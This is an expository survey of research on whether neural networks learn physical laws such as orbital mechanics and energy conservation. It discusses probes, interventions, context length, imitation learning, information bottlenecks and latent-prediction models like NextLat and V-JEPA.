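Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, combined a reading test with an intervention and several controls. Bao trained DreamerV3, a recurrent world model, on video of a frictionless pendulum. Three networks learned from the same video with different random starts. A pendulum without friction keeps a constant energy during each swing, so Bao searched the activations for a quantity C with the lowest value of

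(average variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C)

A low ratio means C hardly changes during one trajectory but differs between trajectories. The candidates for C were polynomials in 12 directions of the network's internal state. The search chose among the best candidates partly by how well they fit the way the state moves. It did not use the pendulum's angle, speed or energy.

In the three trained networks, the C that the search found had correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 with the true energy. But in six untrained networks, the correlations ranged from 0.170 to 0.908, and four of them passed the threshold of 0.7 that Bao had carried over from earlier work. Energy is essentially the only quantity that stays constant during a frictionless swing and differs between swings, so the search can find something like it in any network that retains the angle and speed. The clearest effect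 of training was to make the result consistent across networks.

Bao then repeated the procedure on video of a pendulum with friction. Such a pendulum has no useful conserved quantity, because it always comes to rest in the same position eventually. The correlations with energy fell to between 0.018 and 0.090, and the best candidates varied almost as much within a trajectory as they did overall. So the search does not find a conserved quantity in every network.

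For the intervention, Bao let the frictionless networks predict 50 frames from their own earlier predictions. C drifted, although it had stayed nearly constant while the networks were receiving real frames. At each step Bao moved the internal state z back toward its starting value of C:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C / |∇C|²

C₀ is the starting value of C, ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At the highest strength, the correction cut the prediction error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Bao also tried to hold 20 random polynomials constant in each network, which typically raised the error by about half.

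In two of the networks, no random polynomial did as well as C. In the third, seven of the 20 reduced the error. The best reduced it by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for C. Bao does not know why that network was different. The gains may also be slightly too high, because Bao used the same 52 trajectories to find C and to measure them.

The networks had therefore learned something close to energy conservation, but their own predictions did not follow it. If those predictions had kept C constant, the correction would have changed nothing. Similarly, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained networks on orbits and mechanical systems and found that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not always come with better long forecasts.

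### Changing the conditions

The most direct way to test whether a network has learned a law is to change something that the law covers but the surface pattern does not, such as the sun's mass or the strength of friction. If the network stays accurate, it cannot be relying on a pattern that the change has broken. The test doesn't require access to the network's internals.

The test has to use conditions outside the range of the training data. Christou and colleagues tested orbits with eccentricities of 0.45 and 0.75, but they note that both values lie within the range their networks had trained on, so good results there could come from ordinary in-distribution accuracy.

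Success outside the range still does not identify the computation. In the task with y = wx, a network can find the answer for a new input x₂ from one example in two ways:

y₂ = (y₁/x₁) x₂ or y₂ = (x₂/x₁) y₁

Both are correct for every slope, so testing on new slopes could not tell them apart. Altering w inside the network could distinguish them, because only the first computes w.

A model that has learned the law can still fail a test for other reasons. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues had bins only for coordinates up to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, so it could not output the position of a planet farther out, even if it had learned the law.

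### A standard of evidence

A linear probe is evidence that training produced a variable only if it recovers the variable clearly better than the same probe does on an untrained network and on the raw inputs. To show that the network uses the variable, researchers should check that editing the variable's internal representation changes the output by the amount the law predicts. Random edits of the same size should not have that effect, and the result should hold in several networks trained from different random starts. The network's predictions should also stay accurate when conditions change so that the surface pattern no longer holds. A network that passes only this last test may have learned something equivalent to the law, but the test does not show how the network computes its predictions.

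Showing that compression pressure made a network learn the law also requires comparing networks that differ only in that pressure. Bao's study includes the untrained networks, random edits and repeated training runs, but it did not vary any compression pressure. Liu and colleagues varied context length, which is one such pressure, but their evidence for Kepler's and Newton's methods inside the networks comes only from linear probes.

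## Shortening the context a model can see

Limiting context length is one of the easiest ways to apply compression pressure, because the researcher only has to cut off the older observations. For planetary orbits, a short context should favour calculating the force, which requires only the two latest positions. Liu and colleagues tested this after removing two other obstacles that could have kept a transformer from learning about forces.

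### Giving the network a map of space

One obstacle was the way Vafa and colleagues fed positions to their transformer. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of 768 numbers, which started out random and changed during training. At first, the lists for neighbouring bins were no more alike than the lists for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

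To see how well it had learned this, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to these lists in the published network. The probe recovered each coordinate with an R² of about 0.86. The bins cover 100 times the Earth's distance from the sun, so even with that R², the typical error is about 11 times the Earth's distance, which is farther than Saturn is from the sun. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can't accurately work out the distances it needs to compute an inverse-square force. Liu and colleagues accept that the network might store a better map in a form that a linear probe would miss.

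They then trained small transformers on sine waves, a simpler stand-in for orbits, to find out what makes a good map. With D training positions and V bins, the results fitted the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Lengthening the lists beyond about eight numbers hardly helped. With 7,000 bins, increasing the training data to 100 million positions brought diminishing returns, but cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. However, coarser bins make the predictions less precise.

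Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the bins and trained the network on the coordinates themselves, with squared error as the loss. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse than using bins. The reason appears to be that errors accumulate. To predict many steps ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, and small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth by restricting the output to a fixed set of positions.

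The remedy was to add random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the target positions exact, so that the network learned to correct slightly wrong inputs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked well on orbits whose semi-major axis (half the ellipse's length) ranged from 0.5 to 2. With the best noise level, networks that used coordinates beat networks that used bins at every dataset size. Without noise, the coordinate networks could lose to the best binned networks when training data was plentiful, as it was in Vafa and colleagues' experiments.

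### Two positions or a hundred

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues simulated single planets orbiting a fixed sun, always with GM = 1. They gave each orbit a random orientation and recorded 100 positions at intervals of 0.2 time units. They then trained transformers with different context lengths on these orbits, fitted linear probes throughout each network and kept the best score for each quantity.

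The force probes tested for the size of the force and its two components. The ellipse probes tested for the two semi-axis lengths and the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. The vector points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach, and its length is proportional to the eccentricity. All four ellipse quantities stay constant along an orbit, while the force changes.

| Context length | Force probes (R²) | Ellipse probes (R²) |
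|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

At lengths in between, the scores changed steadily from one pattern to the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a short context produces a Newtonian model and a long one produces a Keplerian model. A caption in the paper's appendix reverses this trend, but the main text and main figure both match the direction given here.

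The longer context also gave lower prediction errors. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out their errors. Newton's recipe uses only two positions and doesn't average out their errors. If both positions have random errors with standard deviation σ, the straight-line part of the prediction, 2r(t) − r(t − Δt), has an error of √5 σ. For σ = 0.1 that is about 0.22, while the sun's pull bends the path of a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 in one step.

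A researcher who chose the context length by prediction error would therefore have chosen the long one. Liu and colleagues tried a length of 2 because they already knew that Newton's law relates each position to the two before it. In the conference version of the paper, they write that such general assumptions require little knowledge of the law, but that the law is impossible to learn without them. One kind of orbit and one family of networks are too little evidence to conclude that it is impossible. Internò and colleagues object that studies of other trained networks suggest causal structure can emerge without such constraints.

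### How much the force probe proves

With a context of two positions, the force may be readable no matter how the network makes its predictions. To see why, write the next and previous positions in terms of the present velocity v, the acceleration a, and the rate j at which the acceleration changes:

r(t + Δt) = r(t) + vΔt + ½aΔt² + ⅙jΔt³ + …

r(t − Δt) = r(t) − vΔt + ½aΔt² − ⅙jΔt³ + …

Adding the two lines cancels the terms in v and j. What remains, up to an error of order Δt⁴, is

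r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

and therefore

a ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

The last formula is linear in the three positions. The network receives two of them as input, and if it predicts well, its output is close to the third. With Δt = 0.2, a linear probe on a layer that holds all three can recover the acceleration by multiplying them by 25, −50 and 25 and adding the results. The acceleration is the force per unit of mass, so the probe appears to have found the force. But a network could pass this test however it arrived at the next position, even if it had memorised a huge table of position pairs.

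The same reasoning could explain why the force scores are lower at context length 100. A network that sees two positions has to keep the earlier one available, because it can't compute the planet's velocity without it. With a hundred positions, the network can compute the velocity from many combinations of them, so it depends less on keeping that one separate. The drop from 0.999 to 0.9 could therefore reflect which positions are easy to read from the activations, rather than a change from computing forces to fitting ellipses.

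The derivation doesn't fully explain the probe scores. It covers the two components of the force, but Liu and colleagues also report high scores for the force's size, which is not a linear function of those components. The derivation also assumes short time steps. For a circular orbit at distance 1, the formula is accurate to about 0.3%. But on the smallest and most elongated orbits in the data, the planet passes the sun at a distance of 0.1, where the formula underestimates the acceleration by a factor of about five. To be accurate there, a probe would need more than a linear combination of these three positions. Since the sun's mass never varied, the probe might use nonlinear functions of the planet's current position, which even an untrained network can contain.

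Good prediction can also raise probe scores for methods that a network doesn't use. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study of a mass on a spring, the more accurate transformers better encoded the quantities used in all three candidate methods, even though the evidence favoured only one. An intervention would test the orbit networks more directly. If a network computes its prediction from the force, changing its internal value for the acceleration should move the predicted position by the change times Δt².

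### Locality is not brevity

Even if the short-context network computes forces, it need not have a shorter description. A context limit makes predictions depend only on the recent past, but a model can meet that limit and still be large. A table indexed by pairs of recent positions does so, yet it needs 100 million entries if each of the four coordinates has 100 possible values. Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of isolated orbits also take about the same number of bits, so a preference for brevity does little to favor one over the other.

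The short context made predictions worse, which also increased the number of bits needed to encode the data, so a researcher minimising total description length might have rejected it. It could still be the better choice if it led to a model that works on a wider range of problems. Liu and colleagues speculate that it does, but they did not test their networks on data from outside the training distribution.

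A short context probably helps a network recover after a sudden change in orbit, whether or not the network computes forces. Suppose a passing star knocks a planet onto a new ellipse and then moves away. Once two positions on the new orbit are available, the input to a network with context length 2 contains nothing from the old orbit. The network should predict accurately again if it has trained on similar orbits. The input to a network with context length 100 still contains 98 positions from the old orbit, and its training data may never have included such a mixture. A test of this kind could therefore show a real benefit of dropping old positions from the input, but it wouldn't show that the network had learned the law.

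In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the paper, lead author Ziming Liu argues that a strict context limit is undesirable for tasks that need long-term consistency, such as generating video. Liu suggests making only some of the transformer's attention heads local. Attention heads combine information from different items in the context. The local heads could then calculate how things change from moment to moment, while the others kept track of the whole sequence.

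### Copying from the context

A long context also allows a simpler method than fitting an ellipse. An isolated planet repeats its path, so a network can find when the planet was last in the same place and copy what came next. Liu and colleagues gave a network 50 positions and had it predict the next 50. By Kepler's third law, a little over half of their orbits complete a full loop within the first 50. The high ellipse scores suggest that the long-context network did more than copy, but they don't show how much of its accuracy depended on the ellipse.

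Copying works surprisingly well even on chaotic systems, which never repeat exactly. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, compared it with time-series foundation models, large networks trained on many kinds of measurements to forecast new series without further training. Their copying program, which has no trained weights and contains no physics, takes the last few values of a series, finds the most similar stretch earlier in the context, and outputs whatever followed it.

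Zhang and Gilpin tested context parroting on 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Given 512 past values, it had lower average errors than all the foundation models they tested and better reproduced the long-term pattern of motion. It also used about a millionth of the computation of Chronos, one of the best of those models. On turbulence, heart recordings, electronic circuits and coupled oscillators, it was the only method to rank in the top three on every task and measure, though it was not always the best.

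Chronos often copies too, probably with a circuit called an induction head. If B followed A earlier in the context, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. Language models develop the same circuit when they train on text, which may be why some can forecast physical measurements without having trained on any.

Copying gets better as the context grows, and the rate of improvement depends on the geometry of the motion. If a system's states fill a d-dimensional region, the distance from the current state to the nearest of L earlier ones shrinks roughly as L^(−1/d). The error of the next prediction shrinks at the same rate:

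error ∝ L^(−1/d)

For a two-dimensional region, quadrupling the context halves the error. Zhang and Gilpin found the expected relation across their chaotic systems, with a correlation of about 0.85 between the predicted and measured exponents. Steady improvement with longer context is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the equations of motion.

Shortening the context makes copying harder, but the next best method isn't necessarily to use the law. With short contexts, Chronos did better than the copying program. Zhang and Gilpin have not identified how, but they note that Chronos is good at continuing the local trend, which is another surface regularity.

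Transformers can also use a long context in a more general way than copying. In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) trained small transformers on a single coordinate of one simulated system and tested them on a different system without retraining. The transformers forecast the new system better than a baseline that always predicts the average.

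They appear to do this in two stages. A single value of one coordinate does not reveal a system's full state, but a sequence of values can. By Takens' theorem, 2d + 1 successive values are generally enough to reconstruct the geometry of motion that has d dimensions. Bao and colleagues tested the transformers on systems with 3 to 25 variables. The number of past values that a transformer effectively used grew in proportion to the dimension of the motion, although the input did not include that dimension.

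The transformers then estimated how often each reconstructed state led to each of the others. A transfer operator contains these transition probabilities for the whole system. The slowest patterns of change in the transformers' predictions closely matched those of the true transfer operator, and the error in the long-run distribution of states fell in inverse proportion to the context length. This method combines what happened after many similar states, unlike copying, which uses only the best match.

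In these experiments, a long context helped transformers generalise to systems they had never seen. The transformers learned how to gather statistics about a new system, but they did not learn its equations of motion. A model can therefore make good off-distribution predictions without learning the generative law. A strict limit on context would have prevented this kind of generalisation.

### When history misleads an imitator

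The best evidence that a longer context can do harm comes from imitation learning, where a network learns to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can accurately predict the recorded braking from the light, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian to predict braking instead.

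Past actions can mislead a network in the same way. A driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, so a network can predict the recorded actions well by repeating the last one. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, in which a network that received the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when the networks drove, the one without the history went almost twice as far and averaged 3.4 collisions, compared with 6.5 for the other, though the counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong, where printing the previous action on the screen improved predictions of the expert's moves but lowered the score in play.

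*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Removing the history removes a surface regularity, as the compression-pressure hypothesis would suggest. However, later studies show that the harm depends on how the network trains as well as how much history it receives.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the expert knows something the learner has to infer from what happens. Access to the history made the learner perform worse when it trained only on recordings of the expert. When it also trained on situations its own actions had produced, it used the history to work out the missing information.

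Some newer networks use the past too little. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a robot's previous action predicts its next one, and compared the result with human demonstrations. Older networks relied on their previous action more than the human experts did. In newer diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, the link between successive actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the experts' demonstrations.

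The remedy was to train the network to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which forced it to keep more information about the past. This worked better than pressuring the network to discard that information, and it roughly tripled the success rate of long-context policies across six simulated and four real tasks.

Another approach is to keep only the parts of the history that matter. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave robots tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key without opening the same drawer twice. They argue that the main problem is a lack of examples, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations cover only a tiny share of them. Once a robot fumbles a grasp, its history no longer resembles any it was trained on.

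In their method, a separate vision-language model picks out key moments, such as a drawer opening, and the robot's network receives only the images from those moments and the current image. Averaged over four real tasks, robots using this method succeeded 53.6% of the time, compared with 14.4% for robots that saw only the current images, 12.8% for robots that received a longer series of past images, and 31.8% for the method of Torne and colleagues. But the researchers had to specify which events counted as key moments, so the selection relied on human knowledge of each task. On a mug-swapping task, the network with ordinary history caught up once it had enough demonstrations.

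In another experiment, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained part of a network to report how many buttons a robot had pressed so far while entering a password. This made the reports more accurate on new expert demonstrations. But when the robot acted on its own, their accuracy fell to 18%, compared with 86% without the extra training, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. A network can therefore represent the right variable accurately on familiar data but inaccurately when conditions change. High force scores from the orbit probes on ordinary orbits don't rule out a similar failure.

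### When the past is necessary

Two positions were enough for Liu and colleagues because every sun had the same mass, which the network could learn and store in its weights. If the mass varies, two positions give the planet's location and approximate velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull. With a third position, the network can calculate the pull using the acceleration formula above. Vafa and colleagues included suns of many masses, so a network limited to two positions could not have calculated the correct force on their data.

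Measurements of fluids and waves raise a similar problem, because instruments measure only a limited number of points and miss fine ripples that affect what happens next. A perfect measurement would make the past unnecessary whenever the equations for these systems let the complete present state determine the future, as they often do. In the Mori–Zwanzig formalism, from statistical physics, the exact equation for the visible part of a system has three terms. The first depends on the present visible state, the second on all earlier visible states, and the third on unobserved details of the starting state.

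*On the Benefits of Memory for Modeling Time-Dependent PDEs* (Buitrago Ruiz, Marwah and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the second term matters in practice. The test used chaotic waves described by the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, recorded on grids of 32, 64 or 128 points. One network received only the present state, another received the last four states, and a third carried a compressed summary of all earlier states. The table shows each network's error as a fraction of the true wave's size, for one of the three viscosities tested.

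| Information available to the network | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state only | 0.446 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| Last four states | 0.308 | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Summary of all earlier states | 0.108 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

On the coarsest grid, the summary cut the error to about a quarter of the memoryless network's. Making the memoryless network eight times larger, with 22.2 million weights, only brought its error down to 0.346, because the missing information was not in its input. On the finest grid, the memoryless network did slightly better than the one with the summary, and the network that received the last four states had 13 times the memoryless network's error. So extra history raised the error when the present state was already nearly complete, though the summary's much smaller effect shows that this depends on how a network handles the history.

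Hur, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Memory Do We Need?*, varied the weight on memory in a similar network. The best weight was zero on the finest grid at all three viscosities they tested, and between 0.5 and 0.75 on the coarsest. They then built a network that learns the weight during training, using an estimate of how much detail the grid misses. The average learned weight was about 0.7 on the coarse grid and nearly zero on the fine one. On the coarse grid, this network's errors were 55 to 79% lower than those of the best fixed-weight network.

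Hur and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that the benefit of memory disappears as the grid becomes finer. The proof covers only the information that a coarse grid hides. Memory can remain useful at any resolution if the measurements are noisy or the system has a hidden parameter, such as an unknown solar mass.

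## Narrowing the internal representation

Unlike a short context, a bottleneck lets a network read a long history but limits how much information it can pass along internally. In the usual design, an encoder network turns the input X into a few numbers Z, called latent variables, and a decoder network predicts the target Y from Z alone. For orbits, X could be a hundred past positions and Y the next position.

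### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code for X that preserves as much information as possible about Y. Written as an objective, the encoder should minimise

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes the bits that the code keeps about the input, and the second rewards the bits that it provides about the target. The constant β sets the relative weight of the two, so that one bit about the target offsets β bits about the input.

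Suppose each input contains 20 bits, of which ten determine the target and ten are irrelevant. Copying the whole input scores 20 − 10β, keeping only the useful bits scores 10 − 10β, and keeping nothing scores 0, where lower is better. Keeping only the useful bits always beats copying everything, but it beats keeping nothing only when β exceeds 1, so the best code changes abruptly at β = 1. Wu and Fischer, in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, observed sudden jumps in prediction accuracy as they increased β.

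A researcher can also cap the first term directly by limiting the number of values Z can take. As *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) notes, a code with N codewords carries at most log₂ N bits, so 1,024 codewords carry at most ten bits.

The information bottleneck can strip noise and irrelevant detail from a hundred positions of a planet, but its objective cannot distinguish Kepler's description of the orbit from Newton's. The planet's position and velocity can be converted into its ellipse and its place on that ellipse, and back again. Mutual information stays the same when Z is rewritten without loss, so both descriptions get the same score at every β.

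### A version for neural networks

Mutual information is hard to calculate for most networks. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced both terms with bounds that ordinary training can optimise. For each input x, their encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent variable, and the network draws z at random from the resulting bell curve. The loss for one example, averaged over the random draws, is

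−log q(y|z) + β KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

The first term is the usual prediction loss, where q(y|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct answer. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's bell curve p(z|x) lies from a fixed reference curve r(z) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two curves coincide for every input, z reveals nothing about x and the cost is zero. For a single latent variable, the cost in nats is

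½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If σ is 0.1 and μ² averages 0.99, this comes to 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, enough to distinguish about ten values. To store a number more precisely, the encoder has to reduce σ, which increases the penalty.

Both substitutions are conservative, because an imperfect decoder understates the information about the target and an imperfect reference curve overstates the information about the input. Alemi and colleagues multiply the compression term by β, so in their version a larger β means more compression.

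On images of handwritten digits, a bottleneck network with 256 latent variables misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose steeply when z carried fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, because it could no longer distinguish ten digits. But the best results came when z carried roughly 10 to 100 bits, several times more than the answer requires, so the tightest bottleneck that can still express the answer is not necessarily the best one.

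### Does ordinary training compress by itself?

An explicit bottleneck would matter less if ordinary training already compressed a network's representations. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) argued in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks* that it does. In their experiments, the information that hidden layers held about the input rose while the network fitted its data, then fell. They suggested that randomness in training caused this compression, and that the compression explained why networks generalise.

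Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed all three claims. They reproduced the original result with a small network that sorted 4,096 input patterns into two classes. Its units used the tanh function, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. When they switched to ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the information about the input kept rising and the compressing phase disappeared.

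A single unit with one weight shows how the measured information depends on the activation function. The researchers measure information by sorting the unit's outputs into bins. As the weight grows, tanh pushes almost every output close to −1 or 1, so nearly all inputs land in the two outermost bins, which leaves about one bit of information. A ReLU unit's outputs have no upper limit, so they spread over more bins as the weight grows.

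The bins are part of the measurement, and the network does not use them. Without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is generally infinite. Saxe and colleagues also describe networks that compute the same function but differ in measured information. In their experiments, compression and generalisation each occurred without the other. Compression stayed about the same when they removed the randomness from training.

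"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" reports an experiment that supports a weaker version of the idea that networks compress their inputs during training. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, hidden layers lost information about them, even though their total information about the input increased. This happened while the network was fitting its data, with no separate compression phase. Ordinary training can therefore filter out irrelevant inputs, but it does not reliably produce a compact representation without an added constraint.

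### Angles seen from Earth

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) used a bottleneck to look for physical variables. Their network, SciNet, encodes measurements into a few latent variables. The decoder receives these variables and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time.

The bottleneck worked best in the pendulum experiment. SciNet received 50 positions of a damped pendulum and had three latent variables, trained under the same kind of penalty that Alemi and colleagues used. After training, one variable varied with the strength of the damping and another with the spring constant. The third hardly changed, because two variables were enough and the penalty suppressed the extra one.

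In their best-known experiment, the network had to predict where the Sun and Mars would appear in the sky. It received the angles of both as seen from Earth, and then had to predict the same angles week by week, for up to 50 weeks. If φ_E and φ_M are the angles of Earth and Mars around the sun, and R_E and R_M the sizes of their orbits, Mars appears at the angle θ given by

tan θ = (R_M sin φ_M − R_E sin φ_E) / (R_M cos φ_M − R_E cos φ_E)

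SciNet's predictions were accurate to within 0.4% of a full circle. Its two latent variables were combinations of φ_E and φ_M, although its training data contained only angles measured from Earth.

It is tempting to credit the narrow channel, but the channel was not narrow. Two angles went in, two latent variables carried them, and two angles came out. The constraint that mattered was on how the latent variables could change. From one week to the next, the network could only add a constant to each:

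h(t + 1) = h(t) + b

Mars, seen from Earth, speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards, so adding a constant to its angle each week cannot reproduce its motion. Around the sun, Earth advances by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°, so their heliocentric angles satisfy the constraint. The decoder can convert these back into angles seen from Earth.

The constraint also explains why SciNet stored mixtures. If the angles φ_E and φ_M each advance by a constant, so does any linear combination of them, such as 2φ_E + φ_M. The update rule therefore doesn't favour storing each planet's angle in a separate variable. Iten and colleagues could recognise the mixtures because they already knew which angles to compare them with.

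Having variables that change simply over time is different from having few variables, and for orbits it seems to favour Kepler's description. An isolated planet's ellipse has a fixed length, eccentricity and direction, and the time since the planet's closest approach to the sun increases by the same amount at every step. These four numbers therefore satisfy SciNet's update rule exactly, leaving the difficult geometry to the decoder. Position and velocity do not satisfy it, because their changes depend on the force. SciNet's data came from planets moving in circles at constant speed, so the experiment did not involve forces.

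#### Choosing the width

Iten and colleagues fixed the number of latent variables in advance at two for the solar system and one for a collision experiment. They varied it only for quantum bits. The prediction error fell until SciNet had two latent variables for one quantum bit and six for a pair, the numbers quantum mechanics requires, and then changed little.

Counting variables this way makes sense only if the decoder is smooth, meaning that small changes in Z cause small changes in the answer. Otherwise one variable could hold all the information, for example by interleaving the digits of 0.1234 and 0.5678 to get 0.15263748. Iten and colleagues proved that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least as many latent variables as the data have independent degrees of freedom relevant to the questions.

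Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed much of the remaining hindsight. They trained networks with one to four latent variables on the solar-system data and let a small network f learn how the variables change:

dh/dt = f(h)

One latent variable gave a much higher loss than two, while three or four reduced it only slightly further. The researchers chose two, the smallest number that did not noticeably raise the loss. The learned f was nearly constant, and the latent variables were again mixtures of the heliocentric angles. The network therefore learned uniform motion without having it imposed, though the researchers still had to decide how much extra loss was acceptable.

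Their gravity experiment comes closer to a force law. The network learned how an object's distance r from a central mass changes over time, given its starting distance r₀. In suitable units the law is

d²r/dt² = (1/r²)(r₀²/r − 1)

Two latent variables were again enough. They matched mixtures of r and its rate of change, and f matched the corresponding mixtures of velocity and acceleration. The network could instead have stored the starting distance and the elapsed time, which change trivially, and left the decoder to memorise the trajectories.

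The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the objects started with the same velocity in these units. At any one moment the data therefore form a single curve, which a linear mixture of two quantities can fit fairly easily. A companion experiment with a quantum particle in random force fields avoids this problem because its data points are scattered. In that experiment, the latent variables also matched mixtures of the correct quantities, the wave function and its slope, with an average error of about 1%.

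To separate the mixtures, Li, Gu and Wu also assumed that the true equations are second-order, meaning that they specify accelerations. This worked for gravity and for the quantum particle but failed for a particle with spin, which needs four variables.

### Predicting the next internal state

Transformers do not have a bottleneck of this kind, because they can look back at every earlier item in the context whenever they need it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a training objective that discourages this. Their method, NextLat, takes the transformer's final activations h_t at step t, together with the next item x_{t+1}, and trains a second, small network g so that

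g(h_t, x_{t+1}) ≈ h_{t+1}

The small network has no access to the context, so it can predict well only if h_t already contains whatever the transformer will need from the past. Training still includes the usual loss for predicting the next item, and the transformer can run without g afterward.

Teoh and colleagues proved that if both predictions are perfect, h_t is a belief state, which means that once h_t is known, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the future. Intuitively, h_t is enough because one can use it to predict the next item, use g to update the state, predict the item after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. The theorem doesn't show that h_t is compact, since a state that stored the entire history would also meet both conditions. Any pressure to discard information must come from the limited size of h_t and the simplicity of g.

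The main test used random taxi routes through Manhattan, where the true map has 4,580 intersections. All the transformers chose legal turns 100% of the time on ordinary routes. The table compares them on other measures. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Consistency is how often a model gives the same continuation for two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The last two columns give the share of a model's routes between new pairs of places that are valid, first without and then with random detours.

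| Training objective | Effective rank | Consistency | Valid routes | With detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 160.1 | 0.65 | 97.0% | 85.0% |
| Several turns, predicted separately | 57.7 | 0.64 | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Several turns, predicted jointly | 215.8 | 0.32 | 97.1% | 87.0% |
| Next latent state (NextLat) | 52.7 | 0.71 | 98.7% | 95.0% |

NextLat had the lowest rank and was best or tied for best in every other column. But a transformer that predicted several turns separately handled detours equally well, and its rank was almost as low, even though it did not predict latent states. The model with the highest rank was no worse on new routes than the transformer trained only on the next turn. A compact representation may help, but these results do not isolate its effect.

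In a smaller but more striking experiment, Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track repeated rearrangements of five objects in 12-step sequences. On 36-step sequences, the transformer failed, while the small network g, running on its own, was more than 95% accurate. g had learned an update rule that it could keep applying. The transformer probably failed more because of its depth than its memory, since a two-layer transformer failed even when trained on 36 steps.

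The benefits for language were modest. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, NextLat raised average accuracy on standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2% but made next-word prediction slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues did not examine what the latent states contained, so it is unclear whether those states held variables of the process behind the data.

### Predicting video without pixels

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, also predict latent states, but they do not have to predict the raw data as well. One encoder processes the visible part of an image or video and another processes the target. A predictor then tries to get from the first representation to the second:

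loss = d(g(z_visible), z_target)

where d is a distance. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains the appeal. A network that has to reconstruct pixels spends capacity on texture and lighting, while a JEPA can leave out whatever it cannot predict. This is a form of compression pressure even if the latent state contains many numbers. Taken too far, it leads to collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every input and the loss is zero. JEPAs need extra measures to prevent this, such as updating the target encoder only slowly.

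In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, with a method from infant psychology. They showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. The model passed if its prediction error was higher for the impossible video. Random guessing would be right for 50% of the pairs.

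V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys videos but only 66% and 62% on two other sets. A model that predicted pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks, but that comparison is suggestive at best because the two models also differed in their training data. V-JEPA's own result was robust, since a version trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70% on every property the researchers examined in that test.

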